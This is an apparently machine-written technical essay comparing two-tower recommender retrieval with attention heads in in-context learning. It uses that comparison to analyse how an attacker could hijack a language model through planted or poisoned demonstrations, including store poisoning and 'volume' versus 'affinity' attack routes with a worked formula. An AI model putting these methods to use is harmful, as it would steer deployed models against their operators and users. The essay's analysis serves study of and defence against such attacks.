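# Recommender system failures as a guide to adversarial demonstrations in language models

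## Two-tower retrieval and in-context learning explained

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each example, usually an input with its label or answer, is called a demonstration. A developer can set a model a new task by writing a few lines of text, but an attacker who writes or alters some of the demonstrations can push the model towards an answer that its operator did not intend.

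A two-tower model encodes a request and each item separately, then scores the pair by the similarity of the two vectors. Large online services use such models to pick a short list of posts, videos or products for each user from a very large catalogue. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024), Yu and Ananiadou proposed that a small set of attention heads, which are components inside a language model, compares the input with the demonstrations much as two towers compare a user with items. Recommenders have known weaknesses, including a bias towards popular items, fake user profiles that promote a product, and items whose vectors match almost any request. If attention heads work in a similar way, those weaknesses may predict how demonstrations can hijack a language model, and some of the defences may also carry over. Very few studies test this directly, so most of the comparison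 is inference from one field to the other.

### Two encoders and a dot product

Large-scale recommenders usually work in stages. *Lessons Learned Addressing Dataset Bias in Model-Based Candidate Generation at Twitter* (Virani, Baxter and colleagues, 2020) describes a fast candidate generator that narrows the whole corpus to a manageable set, which a heavier model then ranks. The two-tower model generates the candidates. Its design goes back to Deep Structured Semantic Models, a document-retrieval system (*CS3*, 2026).

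One tower is a neural network that turns what the service knows about the user into a vector **u**. The other tower turns an item's text or features into a vector **v** of the same length. The score is usually their dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results:

score(user, item) = **u** · **v** = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

Some systems instead use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors so that only their direction matters. Jaiswal (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Two Tower Recommendation Models*, notes that if each tower receives only an identity code for its user or item, the model reduces to collaborative filtering by matrix factorisation. With features that describe the user and item as input, it can also score an item that no one has rated yet.

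The towers learn together, from observed pairs. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval*, a study from Meta, set out the usual objective. Take a batch of B pairs, each a user and an item that this user chose. For user b, the chosen item is the positive example and the other B − 1 items in the batch serve as negatives. The loss for that user is

loss(b) = −log [ exp(s(b, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(b, j)/τ) ]

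where s(b, j) is the score of user b with item j, and τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the model separates high scores from low ones. The fraction in brackets is a softmax: it turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Lowering the loss raises the score of the chosen item relative to the rest.

The choice of negatives strongly affects what a two-tower model recommends. At Twitter, Virani and colleagues first trained a model only on tweets that users had already been shown, counting the ignored ones as negatives. It recommended content in the wrong language to over 75% of users. The training data contained almost no truly bad matches, so the model had not learned to avoid them. Adding randomly drawn negatives fixed this problem but made the model worse at telling engaging tweets from merely relevant ones.

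Speed comes from the separation of the towers. An item's vector does not depend on who is asking, so the service can compute every item vector in advance and store them all in an index. When a request arrives, only the user tower has to run, once, and a search then returns the K items with the highest scores. (In practice this is an approximate nearest-neighbour search, which tolerates a few errors in return for much higher speed.)

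The drawback is that a two-tower model combines user and item only in the final dot product. A cross-encoder processes both texts together and can relate any word of one to any word of the other. Xu and colleagues call it more expressive, but its output depends on the specific pair, so it can't be computed in advance and the network must run again for every candidate. *A Learnable Fully Interacted Two-Tower Model for Pre-Ranking System* (2025) also attributes the limits of the dot product to the late interaction between user and item.

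There is a geometric limit too. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions d the vectors need if some query is to exist for every possible set of k documents out of n, such that those k documents outscore all others by a margin of at least 2γ. For vectors of length one they proved that

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof is a packing argument: two queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many points at that spacing. With γ = 0.1, a million documents and k = 100, the bound is 425 dimensions; with k = 1,000 it is 3,296, more than most web-scale search uses. Below the bound, some combinations of documents are out of reach for every query, however good the training. None of this has pushed the design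 out of use. Xu and colleagues report that a two-tower model with a language model as its encoder matched Meta's classic version with 0.5% of the training data.

### A prompt with four examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) established the terms now used for in-context learning. Zero-shot means an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot means one demonstration, and few-shot means several, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. The paper's model, GPT-3, was tested without changing its weights. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few.

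A small sentiment task shows the format:

> A. Review: Warm and funny throughout. Sentiment: positive
>
> B. Review: Funny in places, but far too long. Sentiment: negative
>
> C. Review: I wanted my money back. Sentiment: negative
>
> D. Review: A gripping thriller. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: A warm, funny film. Sentiment:

As always, the model is predicting the next piece of text. The four finished lines make a label the likely continuation, and their content affects which label it predicts. Deleting the lines removes their influence.

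Demonstrations still affect recent models, sometimes for the worse. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 32 on a task of tracking positions in a graph. Every model did better with demonstrations than without, and the gains levelled off as the number grew. But in *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that demonstrations hurt models trained to reason at length. On the mathematics competition AIME 2025, one retrieved worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. The models still used the demonstrations. One of the two causes that Wang and colleagues identified was that the models treated a similar question as the same question and copied its steps almost word for word, which would help an attacker.

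### One attention head, with numbers

Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another's.

For every token, a head computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current representation by three learned matrices. The query vector searches, the key vector is what the query is matched against, and the value vector is what the head passes on when it finds a match. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every available key, divides each result by √dₖ (where dₖ is the length of the key vectors), applies a softmax, and adds up the value vectors in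 proportion to the resulting weights. In matrix form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The division keeps long vectors from producing very large scores, which would put nearly all the weight on one token and stall training. A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original design, and each has its own matrices, so it scores matches differently.

In a simplified attention calculation for the review prompt, each demonstration has one key of two numbers. Real attention heads have a key for every token and much longer vectors. The query for the new review is (2, 1). This example omits the division by √dₖ, which would only flatten the weights.

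| Demonstration | Label | Key | Score | Top-2 retrieval | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | (1, 1) | 3 | returned | 0.64 |
| B | negative | (1, 0) | 2 | returned | 0.24 |
| C | negative | (0, 1) | 1 | dropped | 0.09 |
| D | positive | (1, −2) | 0 | dropped | 0.03 |

The scores are the same for both procedures. A retriever with k = 2 returns A and B and discards C and D, while the attention head uses all four. If the value vector is +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, the head's output is 0.64 − 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.03, or about +0.35, which favors the positive label.

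If the prompt contains a second copy of C, top-2 retrieval still returns A and B, but the head's output falls to +0.24 because the copy takes a share of the weight even though it matches the input poorly. Lengthening a key affects both procedures alike. If B's key becomes (2, 0), its direction stays the same, but its score rises to 4 and it overtakes A. Under cosine similarity, its score would not change.

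In *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing*, Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues (2025) treat attention as a vector search problem. They list three differences from classical search: attention uses soft weights instead of a hard cut-off, it scores by inner product (another name for the dot product) where distance or cosine is more common, and its queries and keys come from different computations and so occupy different regions of the space. Only the soft weighting separates attention from a two-tower recommender, which normally scores by dot product and often has a different encoder on each side. Mazaré and colleagues also name user-to-item search as a case where the two sides follow different distributions. Soft weighting has a counterpart in the two-tower training loss, which contains a softmax over candidates, and the hard cut-off applies only when the system serves results.

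Some language models now also have a cut-off. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a light "indexer" that scores all earlier tokens, keeps the top k, and restricts attention to them. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) gives k as 2,048 and lists GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 among the models with the same mechanism. A prompt with a few short demonstrations fits within that limit, so each demonstration still receives some weight, but in a very long prompt the indexer can exclude a demonstration entirely.

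Zharkov, Padaki and colleagues (2026), in *Attention via Black-Box Vector Search*, point out that top-k attention is a biased estimate of full attention because it discards the weight on all but the k best keys. In the toy example, keeping only A and B discards 12% of the weight and moves the output from +0.35 to +0.46. The size of the error depends on the head. After setting aside the first token and the most recent ones, Mazaré and colleagues found that for most heads in a Llama 3 model, the best 256 of 100,000 keys carried most of the attention. Heads in the first layer spread their attention much more evenly.

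### A retriever outside the model, heads inside it

Two-tower models can be relevant here in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The literal way is as a demonstration retriever. Early systems put the same demonstrations before every input, but many later ones have a demonstration store, from which a retriever picks examples for each input. According to the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), most retrievers trained for this purpose are dual encoders, another name for two-tower models.

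*Dr.ICL* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains a retriever this way. For each training question, an existing retriever fetched 100 candidate demonstrations. A language model, PaLM-62B, then scored each candidate by the probability it assigned to the correct answer when that candidate was in the prompt. The five best candidates became positives and the worst supplied hard negatives for a contrastive loss like the one above. Compared with the untrained retriever, the trained one raised average accuracy from 49.8% to 51.1% with one demonstration, but only from 54.6% to 54.8% with several.

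Those gains from training the retriever are slim, but the gains from having one at all can be far larger. Li, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning*, built a retriever from two separate BERT encoders with a stored index and gave the language model eight demonstrations per classification input. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the same small model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, scored 57.7% with random demonstrations, 84.3% with those from an off-the-shelf sentence encoder, and 92.4% with those from the trained retriever. The choice of examples alone changed the score by almost 35 points, which suggests that an attacker who controlled that choice might have a large influence on the output, at least with a weak model.

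Current systems often keep the two-tower step and add another after it. The dense retriever in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) passes inputs and candidates through one shared encoder and takes the top k by cosine similarity. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) retrieve 20 candidates by cosine similarity, then rerank them with a decision model that processes the input and each candidate together. Recommenders split the work in the same way. With eight demonstrations, the larger of their two rerankers raised average accuracy by 3.34 and 4.45 percentage points on two small language models. It did so by replacing many of the nearest neighbours, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the most similar examples are not necessarily the most useful.

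Yu and Ananiadou hypothesize that the query and key matrices of certain attention heads in the language model act, figuratively, as the two towers. A retriever decides which demonstrations enter the prompt, and these heads, if the hypothesis holds, decide how much weight each one gets. A weakness of two-tower retrieval therefore applies directly to a demonstration retriever, which is a two-tower system, but is only a prediction for attention heads.

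### What an attacker controls and knows

Attacks on demonstrations differ in what the attacker can write. An attacker who controls whole demonstrations chooses their text and labels, and perhaps their number and order. One who controls only a few words in someone else's demonstration can change how well it matches an input without changing its label. One who controls entries in the store can write complete examples but cannot place them in a prompt directly. For the attack to work, the retriever must select such an entry, and the entry must then influence the language model.

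Who can write to a store depends on how its owner fills it. The survey by Luo and colleagues covers stores of labelled training data, stores that incorporate human feedback, and stores of questions that a language model has answered itself. A fixed, labelled dataset can be attacked mainly by the people who contributed to it, while a store that saves feedback or incoming questions may take in text from any user. Builders of self-answered stores filter them, most often by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the most common one. This tests whether the answer is consistent but doesn't show why someone asked the question.

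Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker who has the weights can compute the vectors exactly and adjust the text to raise a chosen score. One who sees only outputs has to try variants and observe the results. One with neither must work from general knowledge, or prepare the attack on a different model and hope it transfers. When a retriever feeds a language model, an attacker may have different access to each. Retrieval encoders are often public, so someone attacking a closed language model may still be able to work out which stored examples it will receive.

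The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. This rate means little without knowing what counts as success. Forcing any wrong label is much easier than forcing a particular one when there are ten possible labels, but the two goals are the same when there are only two, as in the review prompt.

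## The claim that attention heads work as two towers

Leaving out the scaling, the query-key score of any attention head is **h** W_Q W_Kᵀ **g**ᵀ, where **h** represents the attending position, **g** represents a position it might attend to, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. *Data-Adaptive Mahalanobis Metric Learning for Cross-Head Attention in Transformers* (2026) treats the product W_Q W_Kᵀ as a similarity metric that each head learns independently. In this sense, the architecture makes every head a two-tower scorer, including heads that have nothing to do with demonstrations. Yu and Ananiadou made the more specific, falsifiable claim that in a few heads, the match between the new input and each demonstration decides which label the model gives.

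### Removing six heads at a time

The idea came from a toy prompt in GPT2-large, "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", which the model completes with "foo". The labels have no relevant meaning, so the model has to take the mapping from the prompt. Yu and Ananiadou took one head in layer 22 and translated its vectors into words, using the matrix that turns the model's final state into word probabilities. The value vectors at the "bar" positions gave words such as "BAR" and "Barron". The key vector at the label after "love" gave "kisses", "love" and "charms", and the one after "two" gave words including "three", "two" and "twelve". The query vector at the end of the prompt gave "1" and "one", among vaguer words. In this head, the value held the label and the key held something about the word before the label. The lists are noisy, though. For example, the top words for the key after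 "like" were "style" and "oriented".

The main experiments used Llama-7B and GPT-J, which were already small models in 2024, and five sentence-classification datasets: financial news, news topics, Amazon reviews, hate speech and film reviews. Each prompt had four demonstrations, two from each class, with "foo" and "bar" in place of the real labels. To find the important heads, Yu and Ananiadou set the parameters of each head in the deeper layers to zero, one head at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell. They also calculated how much each head's output raised the log-probability of the predicted label. In each model, six heads that raise the probability of "foo" and six that raise the probability of "bar" ranked in the top ten on both measures. These 12 are the in-context heads, and they make up 1.2% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-7B and 2.7% of the 448 in GPT-J.

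The paper's headline result is that mean accuracy across four cases fell from 87.6% to 24.4%. In each case, the intervention removed only the six heads for the correct label.

| Model | Correct label | Intact | "foo" heads removed | "bar" heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
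| GPT-J | bar | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

Removing the six heads for the wrong label raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Without the "foo" heads, both models answered "bar" almost regardless of the input. Without the "bar" heads, they leaned towards "foo" but got 35.4% and 51.4% of the "bar" prompts right, so their answers still depended on the input. A model that had only lost the ability to match sentences would have to guess, and would score about 50% whichever label was correct. The experiment therefore shows that these heads causally push the prediction towards "foo" or "bar", but not that they choose between the labels by comparing sentences.

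### Attention shifts when the labels swap

The evidence for comparing attention heads to two towers is in the attention weights. Each position's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times its value-output vector (the value vector after the head's output matrix transforms it). Yu and Ananiadou measured the two parts separately. The label positions supplied 99.1% of what the in-context heads contributed to the balance between "foo" and "bar". When "foo" was correct, the "foo" heads in Llama put 0.742 of their attention on the "foo" positions and 0.047 on the "bar" positions.

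Yu and Ananiadou then swapped the labels in every prompt, so that "bar" became correct. In Llama, the "foo" heads' attention to "foo" positions fell by 21.8%, and the "bar" heads' attention to "bar" positions rose by 91.4%. In GPT-J the changes were −43.0% and +86.0%. The label information in Llama's value-output vectors moved the opposite way, rising by 26.5% at the "foo" positions and falling by 10.5% at the "bar" positions, so it can't explain the new prediction. They concluded that the attention scores were the main cause of the switch. However, they only observed that the attention scores and the prediction changed together, and did not transplant the attention pattern of one prompt into another to see whether the answer changed too.

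The "foo" heads in Llama fit the two-tower picture less well. Applying the percentages to their starting values implies that they put about 0.58 of their attention on "foo" and 0.11 on "bar" even when the right answer is "bar". They attend mostly to "foo" whatever the input, and the match with the input adjusts the amount. The "bar" heads behave more like a comparison, with their attention shifting from 0.37 on "foo" and 0.20 on "bar" to roughly the reverse.

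Yu and Ananiadou hypothesized from these results that each label position gathers features of the demonstration before it in the shallow layers, a step they took from earlier work by others. The last position of the prompt gathers features of the new input, mixed with features of the near and far demonstrations. Under this hypothesis, the value-output matrices in the in-context heads extract the label, while the query and key matrices measure how similar the last position is to each label position. Their summary of the paper gives the example of a prompt that labels "France" as "bar" and "Cat" as "foo", then asks about "Dog". The last position resembles "Cat" more than "France", so more of the label "foo" flows into the answer.

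The prompt design leaves another explanation open, because the new input always belonged to the same class as the two nearest demonstrations. A head that attended to whichever label came last would show the same shift when the labels swapped. Yu and Ananiadou tried other orders as part of their account of order bias, and attention to the correct label's positions fell when its demonstrations moved to the front. So position accounts for some of the effect. They also limit the hypothesis to classification and note that the field has no agreed method for deciding which heads are important.

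### Rival accounts of which heads matter

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives an older explanation of in-context learning that also involves a search. It describes heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". The paper presents evidence that these induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as in two-layer ones. Yu and Ananiadou compare the copying done by in-context heads to this mechanism, though in-context heads match related meanings rather than identical tokens.

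Function vectors are a more serious rival explanation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies a small set of heads whose outputs encode the task itself, such as "give the past tense". Adding those outputs while the model processes a prompt with no useful examples makes it do the task. The heads attend most strongly to the answers in the demonstrations, as induction heads might, but several of them show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. If a summary of the task drives the prediction, no single demonstration has to outweigh the others, and a recommender is a poor model of the process.

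Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap, although the scores were correlated. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing function-vector heads did about as little harm to few-shot accuracy as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still caused a large drop. Yin and Steinhardt trace the disagreement with the 2022 paper mainly to its measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That quantity does not track few-shot accuracy. They also found that many function-vector heads are induction heads early in training and change later.

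Another division is between recognizing the possible labels and picking the right one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that do each in models of up to 34 billion parameters. Removing the top 3% of label-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the heads that pick the right label lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced valid answers by only about 10%. Induction heads overlapped mostly with the recognition heads.

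Their attention measurements fit poorly with the two-tower account, which implies that the heads that pick the right label should attend to the labels in the demonstrations. Those heads attended mostly to the text of the new input, while the recognition heads attended more to the labels. One possible reply is that the prompts used ordinary labels, so a model can pick "positive" from the word's meaning without using any demonstration.

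The strongest direct evidence against similarity matching comes from Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*. They tested Gemma-2 2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, changing a verb from present to past, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. At the point where the final position attends to the demonstrations' answers, they replaced the query or key vectors with vectors from a different valid prompt for the same task. If attention depended on how well this input matched these demonstrations, the replacement should have disrupted it. Accuracy hardly changed on any task, with either 3 or 10 demonstrations.

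But searching helps a model little in these tasks. A line that pairs France with Paris teaches the same rule as one that pairs Japan with Tokyo, so it doesn't matter which line the model attends to. In classification, by contrast, only some of the demonstrations carry the right label. Bakalova and colleagues themselves call a similarity-based circuit reasonable for sentence classification, where the inputs are usually either alike or opposed in meaning.

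Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested that case in three newer models: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They mainly used pairs of prompts that differed in one part, such as a sentence or a label. They moved internal activations from one prompt into the other and measured how much this shifted the answer in nats, a unit of log-probability (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the value vectors at the label tokens in Qwen's upper layers carried 86% of the effect. When they kept the labels but replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class, the answer moved by 2.87 nats. In the eight sharpest heads, this second effect came through the keys, not the values.

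This is the division of labour that Yu and Ananiadou proposed, and it now has causal support. Gao and Gao describe about ninety "reader" heads in Qwen that compare the class of the new input with the class stored at each label token and copy the labels that match. When they replaced the outputs of twenty such heads with the outputs those heads would have produced with the classes flipped, the answer moved by between about half and all of the full effect, depending on the model. The two sides of the comparison represent class differently. In Qwen, two heads write the input's class at the end of the prompt, in a direction almost unrelated to the one that stores class in the keys (cosine 0.07), and the readers' matrices translate between the two. A two-tower model with different encoders for users and items does much the same.

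The number of heads differs greatly from the 2024 result. Removing any single reader reduced performance by at most 0.09 nats, so no group of six determines the answer. It is unclear whether the newer models spread the computation across more heads or the older method picked out only the strongest ones. Gao and Gao's main results also cover only two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. The two-tower account has good support for classification with invented labels in small models. The function-vector account fits better for tasks in which every demonstration illustrates the same rule.

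### The argument in four premises

The argument for using recommender failures as a guide to demonstration attacks has four steps. None of the papers above presents it in this form.

1. Query-key similarity decides which demonstration's label wins.
2. Recommender failures come from that form of scoring, and not only from user data or retraining.
3. An attacker can move the relevant keys.
4. So recommender failures predict demonstration attacks.

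Against the first premise, the main objection is that the two sides of the match are not independent. A two-tower recommender and an attention head compute the score of item or demonstration *i* in different ways:

recommender: sᵢ = **u**(x) · **v**(dᵢ)

attention head: sᵢ = **q**(x, d₁, …, dₙ) · **k**(dᵢ, given d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the user or the new input, and dᵢ is the item or demonstration. A two-tower recommender computes the user vector without using the catalogue, so adding an item doesn't change any other item's score. In a prompt, the query at the last position already depends on the demonstrations. A planted demonstration can therefore change the query, as well as the key of every later demonstration. Yu and Ananiadou's hypothesis allows for the change to the query, since it holds that the last position mixes in features of the demonstrations.

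How much this matters depends on the task. Bakalova and colleagues cut the connections between demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B, so that the model had to represent each one separately. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. They then made the past-tense task harder by making seven of the ten verbs ambiguous, such as "put", which is the same in both tenses. The full model still scored 95%, but it scored 56% with the demonstrations isolated. In that setting the model uses the demonstrations to interpret one another, which a two-tower recommender doesn't do with the items in its catalogue.

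The objection is weaker for plain classification. Gao and Gao found that a signal about whether any label has repeated enters the query vector at the end of the prompt, so the query does depend on the demonstrations. But the signal mainly affects whether the heads attend to the labels, and has less effect on which labels they prefer. In three of Qwen's reader heads, it shifted attention towards the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats, relative to the first token of the prompt, where these heads put unused attention. It changed the preference for matching over non-matching labels by less than 0.5 nats.

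The second premise is doubtful because many recommender failures arise in training. The Twitter model's wrong-language recommendations, for instance, came from its choice of negatives. Fake profiles usually work by changing what a recommender learns, whereas a planted demonstration does not change a language model's weights. The premise therefore has to be judged separately for each failure, and it is safer for those that follow from the arithmetic of dot products and softmax, such as the advantage of a long vector or of a point that lies close to many queries.

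On the third premise, Gao and Gao's sentence replacement shows that editing a demonstration can move its key and change the answer, but it is unclear how large a change an attacker can cause. When they replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, the answer moved by only 0.08 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. An attacker who rewords a demonstration to match the input better, without changing its class, might therefore gain almost nothing. However, Gao and Gao used ordinary sentences and did not search for text that produces extreme keys. The effect of changing the class also varied widely between models. The same change moved Qwen's answer by 2.87 nats and Llama's, on a larger set of prompts, by 0.23.

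The conclusion also assumes that matching dominates the output. It may not, in which case an attack could succeed at the matching step and still fail to change the answer. When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", Gao and Gao found that the demonstrations and the meaning of the words contributed about equally to the answer. They also found about two dozen heads in Qwen that work against whichever label the model saw most recently.

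The argument is also difficult to test because some of its predictions would hold even if the analogy were wrong. For example, almost any theory of in-context learning, even one in which the model just counts labels, implies that repeating a label makes the model more likely to predict it. A better test is whether one well-matched demonstration can outweigh many others, because that depends on the attention scores.

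### Label share and two routes of attack

A simple model turns the premises into numbers. It is an illustration devised for this comparison, not a published finding. Suppose that one head does all the matching and attends only to labels, and that demonstration *i* has score sᵢ. The label share of a label L is the fraction of attention that falls on demonstrations bearing it:

share(L) = Σ exp(sᵢ) over demonstrations with label L / Σ exp(sᵢ) over all demonstrations

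The model predicts the label with the largest share. It also assumes that planting a demonstration does not change the other scores. The first objection is to this assumption of independence.

Take n clean demonstrations, all with the correct label and the same score, and m planted ones with the attacker's label. If the planted ones have that score too, the attacker's share is m/(m + n), and the attack succeeds only when m is greater than n. Now raise the score of each planted demonstration by Δ. The attacker wins when

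m · exp(Δ) > n, or Δ > ln(n/m)

A single planted example therefore wins if its score exceeds the others by more than ln n.

| Clean demonstrations | Planted examples needed at equal scores | Score advantage a single planted example must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 17 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 65 | 4.16 |
| 256 | 257 | 5.55 |

An attacker can take two routes. The volume route adds many ordinary examples, as someone might promote a product with many fake profiles. The affinity route adds one example that matches the input unusually well, like an item whose vector lies close to many users. Doubling the clean demonstrations roughly doubles the number of examples the volume route needs, but adds only 0.69 to the advantage the affinity route needs. An attacker can also combine the two, and two planted examples against eight clean ones would each need an advantage of about 1.39. If some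 clean demonstrations already carry the attacker's label, as they would in a balanced prompt, the volume route needs fewer planted examples and the affinity route needs a smaller advantage.

Real heads discriminate much less than the scores in the review example, which ran from 0 to 3. Gao and Gao put a single reader's preference for the matching class at 0.2 to 0.4 nats, with a spread of about 0.5 between individual labels. Against eight clean demonstrations, an affinity attack on such a head would need a key that scores 2.08 above the rest, about four times that spread. Ordinary text probably won't contain such a key by accident.

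Gao and Gao fitted a formula of nearly the same shape to the heads they measured. It has an extra term in the denominator for attention to the first token and to other positions. That term is the same for every label, so it can weaken a head's output without changing which label ranks first. On prompts with twelve demonstrations, the formula matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also carried over to prompts with one demonstration per class, with median errors of 0.07 and 0.04. It failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where it overestimated attention to the matching labels in more than nine heads out of ten.

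The failure seems to come from each head giving matching labels a fixed total amount of attention, however many there are. One head in Qwen gave 0.18 to six of them and 0.19 to nine. If this also holds under an attack by the volume route, mislabelled examples from the input's own class would still take attention away from the clean ones, because they share that fixed amount. Adding more mislabelled examples from other classes would help the attack much less. Gao and Gao did not test either case.

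A result on conflicting demonstrations fits the two-tower model badly. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters tasks that required information from the prompt, such as working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven demonstrations were correct. If all eight had equal scores, the corrupted one would have a label share of 0.125 and should never win. To win, it would need a score advantage above ln 7, or 1.95, and nobody had tuned it to match anything. But in the arithmetic task, when corruption turned a correct answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

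Position explains part of the damage, since the same corruption did more harm in some positions than in others. But attention alone doesn't account for it. Jiao and colleagues compared how much attention each head gave to a demonstration with how much the head's output changed when they corrupted it, and found only a weak correlation. This is evidence against the label-share model, which equates attention with influence, at least for tasks where the language model has to infer a rule. Switching off between five and ten of the heads they identified as most vulnerable or most easily swayed improved accuracy under corruption by up to 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads lowered it.

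## Popularity bias, majority labels and the order of demonstrations

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to rank frequent items above less frequent ones that fit the user better. It resembles majority label bias, a language model's tendency to predict the label that occurs most often among the demonstrations. The two biases could have unrelated causes, so the comparison depends on what causes each one. In a two-tower model, popularity bias has at least three sources: skewed data, the choice of negatives, and the length of the item vectors.

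### Popular items and sampled negatives

Virani and colleagues note that the popularity of candidates at Twitter tends to follow a power law, so a few items supply most of the positive examples. The logs also include only items that an earlier recommender showed, so a model trained on them can reproduce that recommender's biases.

The choice of negatives can make this worse. Suppose one account supplies 1% of the positive pairs in a catalogue of a million accounts, and training draws one negative per positive, with every account equally likely. That account then appears as a positive 10,000 times for every time it appears as a negative. The model can lower its loss by giving the account a high score for everyone, a result Virani and colleagues warn of. Drawing negatives in proportion to their frequency removes the advantage, but Virani and colleagues found that users then engaged much less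 with the recommendations, so they settled on a weighted compromise. As they adjusted the weights to make the model recommend popular accounts more often, its ranking accuracy rose and it made fewer recommendations in the wrong language. Popularity therefore carries some information about what people want.

The Twitter models scored by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so popularity bias doesn't require long vectors. Training can also turn a popular item's vector towards many users' vectors at once.

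### How repeated updates lengthen a vector

A dot-product score depends on the length of an item's vector as well as its direction. For a user with the vector (1, 1), item A at (0.8, 0.6) scores 1.4 and item B at (2, 0) scores 2.0, so the model recommends B. A is much closer to the user's direction, with a cosine of 0.99 compared with 0.71 for B, but B scores higher because its vector is twice as long.

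Atamaniuk (2026), in *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, explains how popular items can end up with longer vectors. Suppose the training loss depends on an item vector **q** only through cosines. Stretching **q** then leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along **q** and is perpendicular to it. If the vector moves by a step Δ**q** directly against that gradient, Pythagoras' theorem gives

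‖**q** + Δ**q**‖² = ‖**q**‖² + ‖Δ**q**‖²

Every step makes the vector longer. An item that starts at length 1 and receives 300 steps of length 0.1 reaches a squared length of 1 + 300 × 0.01 = 4, so its length is 2, the same as item B's. After 30 such steps, its length would be only 1.14.

The theorem requires each item to have its own parameters, as in a plain table of item vectors, so that an update to one item can't move another. The loss must use the item vector only through cosines, and the optimiser must multiply the item's whole gradient by one positive number, without momentum or weight decay. In small tests with 7 users and 19 items, every update was perpendicular when these conditions held. Updates stopped being perpendicular when Atamaniuk added momentum, used the Adam optimiser, trained on dot products or put shared layers in the item tower.

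The steps must also add up to more than the random differences in starting length. Atamaniuk tested this on MovieLens 32M, a set of 32 million film ratings, and on 35 million Amazon book ratings. The table gives the MovieLens result first and the Amazon result second. "Top 1% share" is the proportion of each user's top 100 recommendations that came from the most frequent 1% of items. The last column gives the results of ranking items with the same trained model after setting every item vector to length one.

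| Item tower | Correlation of frequency and length | Top 1% share, dot product | Top 1% share, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, large total movement | 0.66 / 0.63 | 72% / 60% | 29% / 6% |
| Table, small total movement | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.7% / 1.0% | 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Table, with a sequential user tower | 0.57 / 0.61 | 63% / 98% | 32% / 11% |
| Table plus a shared content network | 0.47 / 0.40 | 51% / 89% | 50% / 69% |

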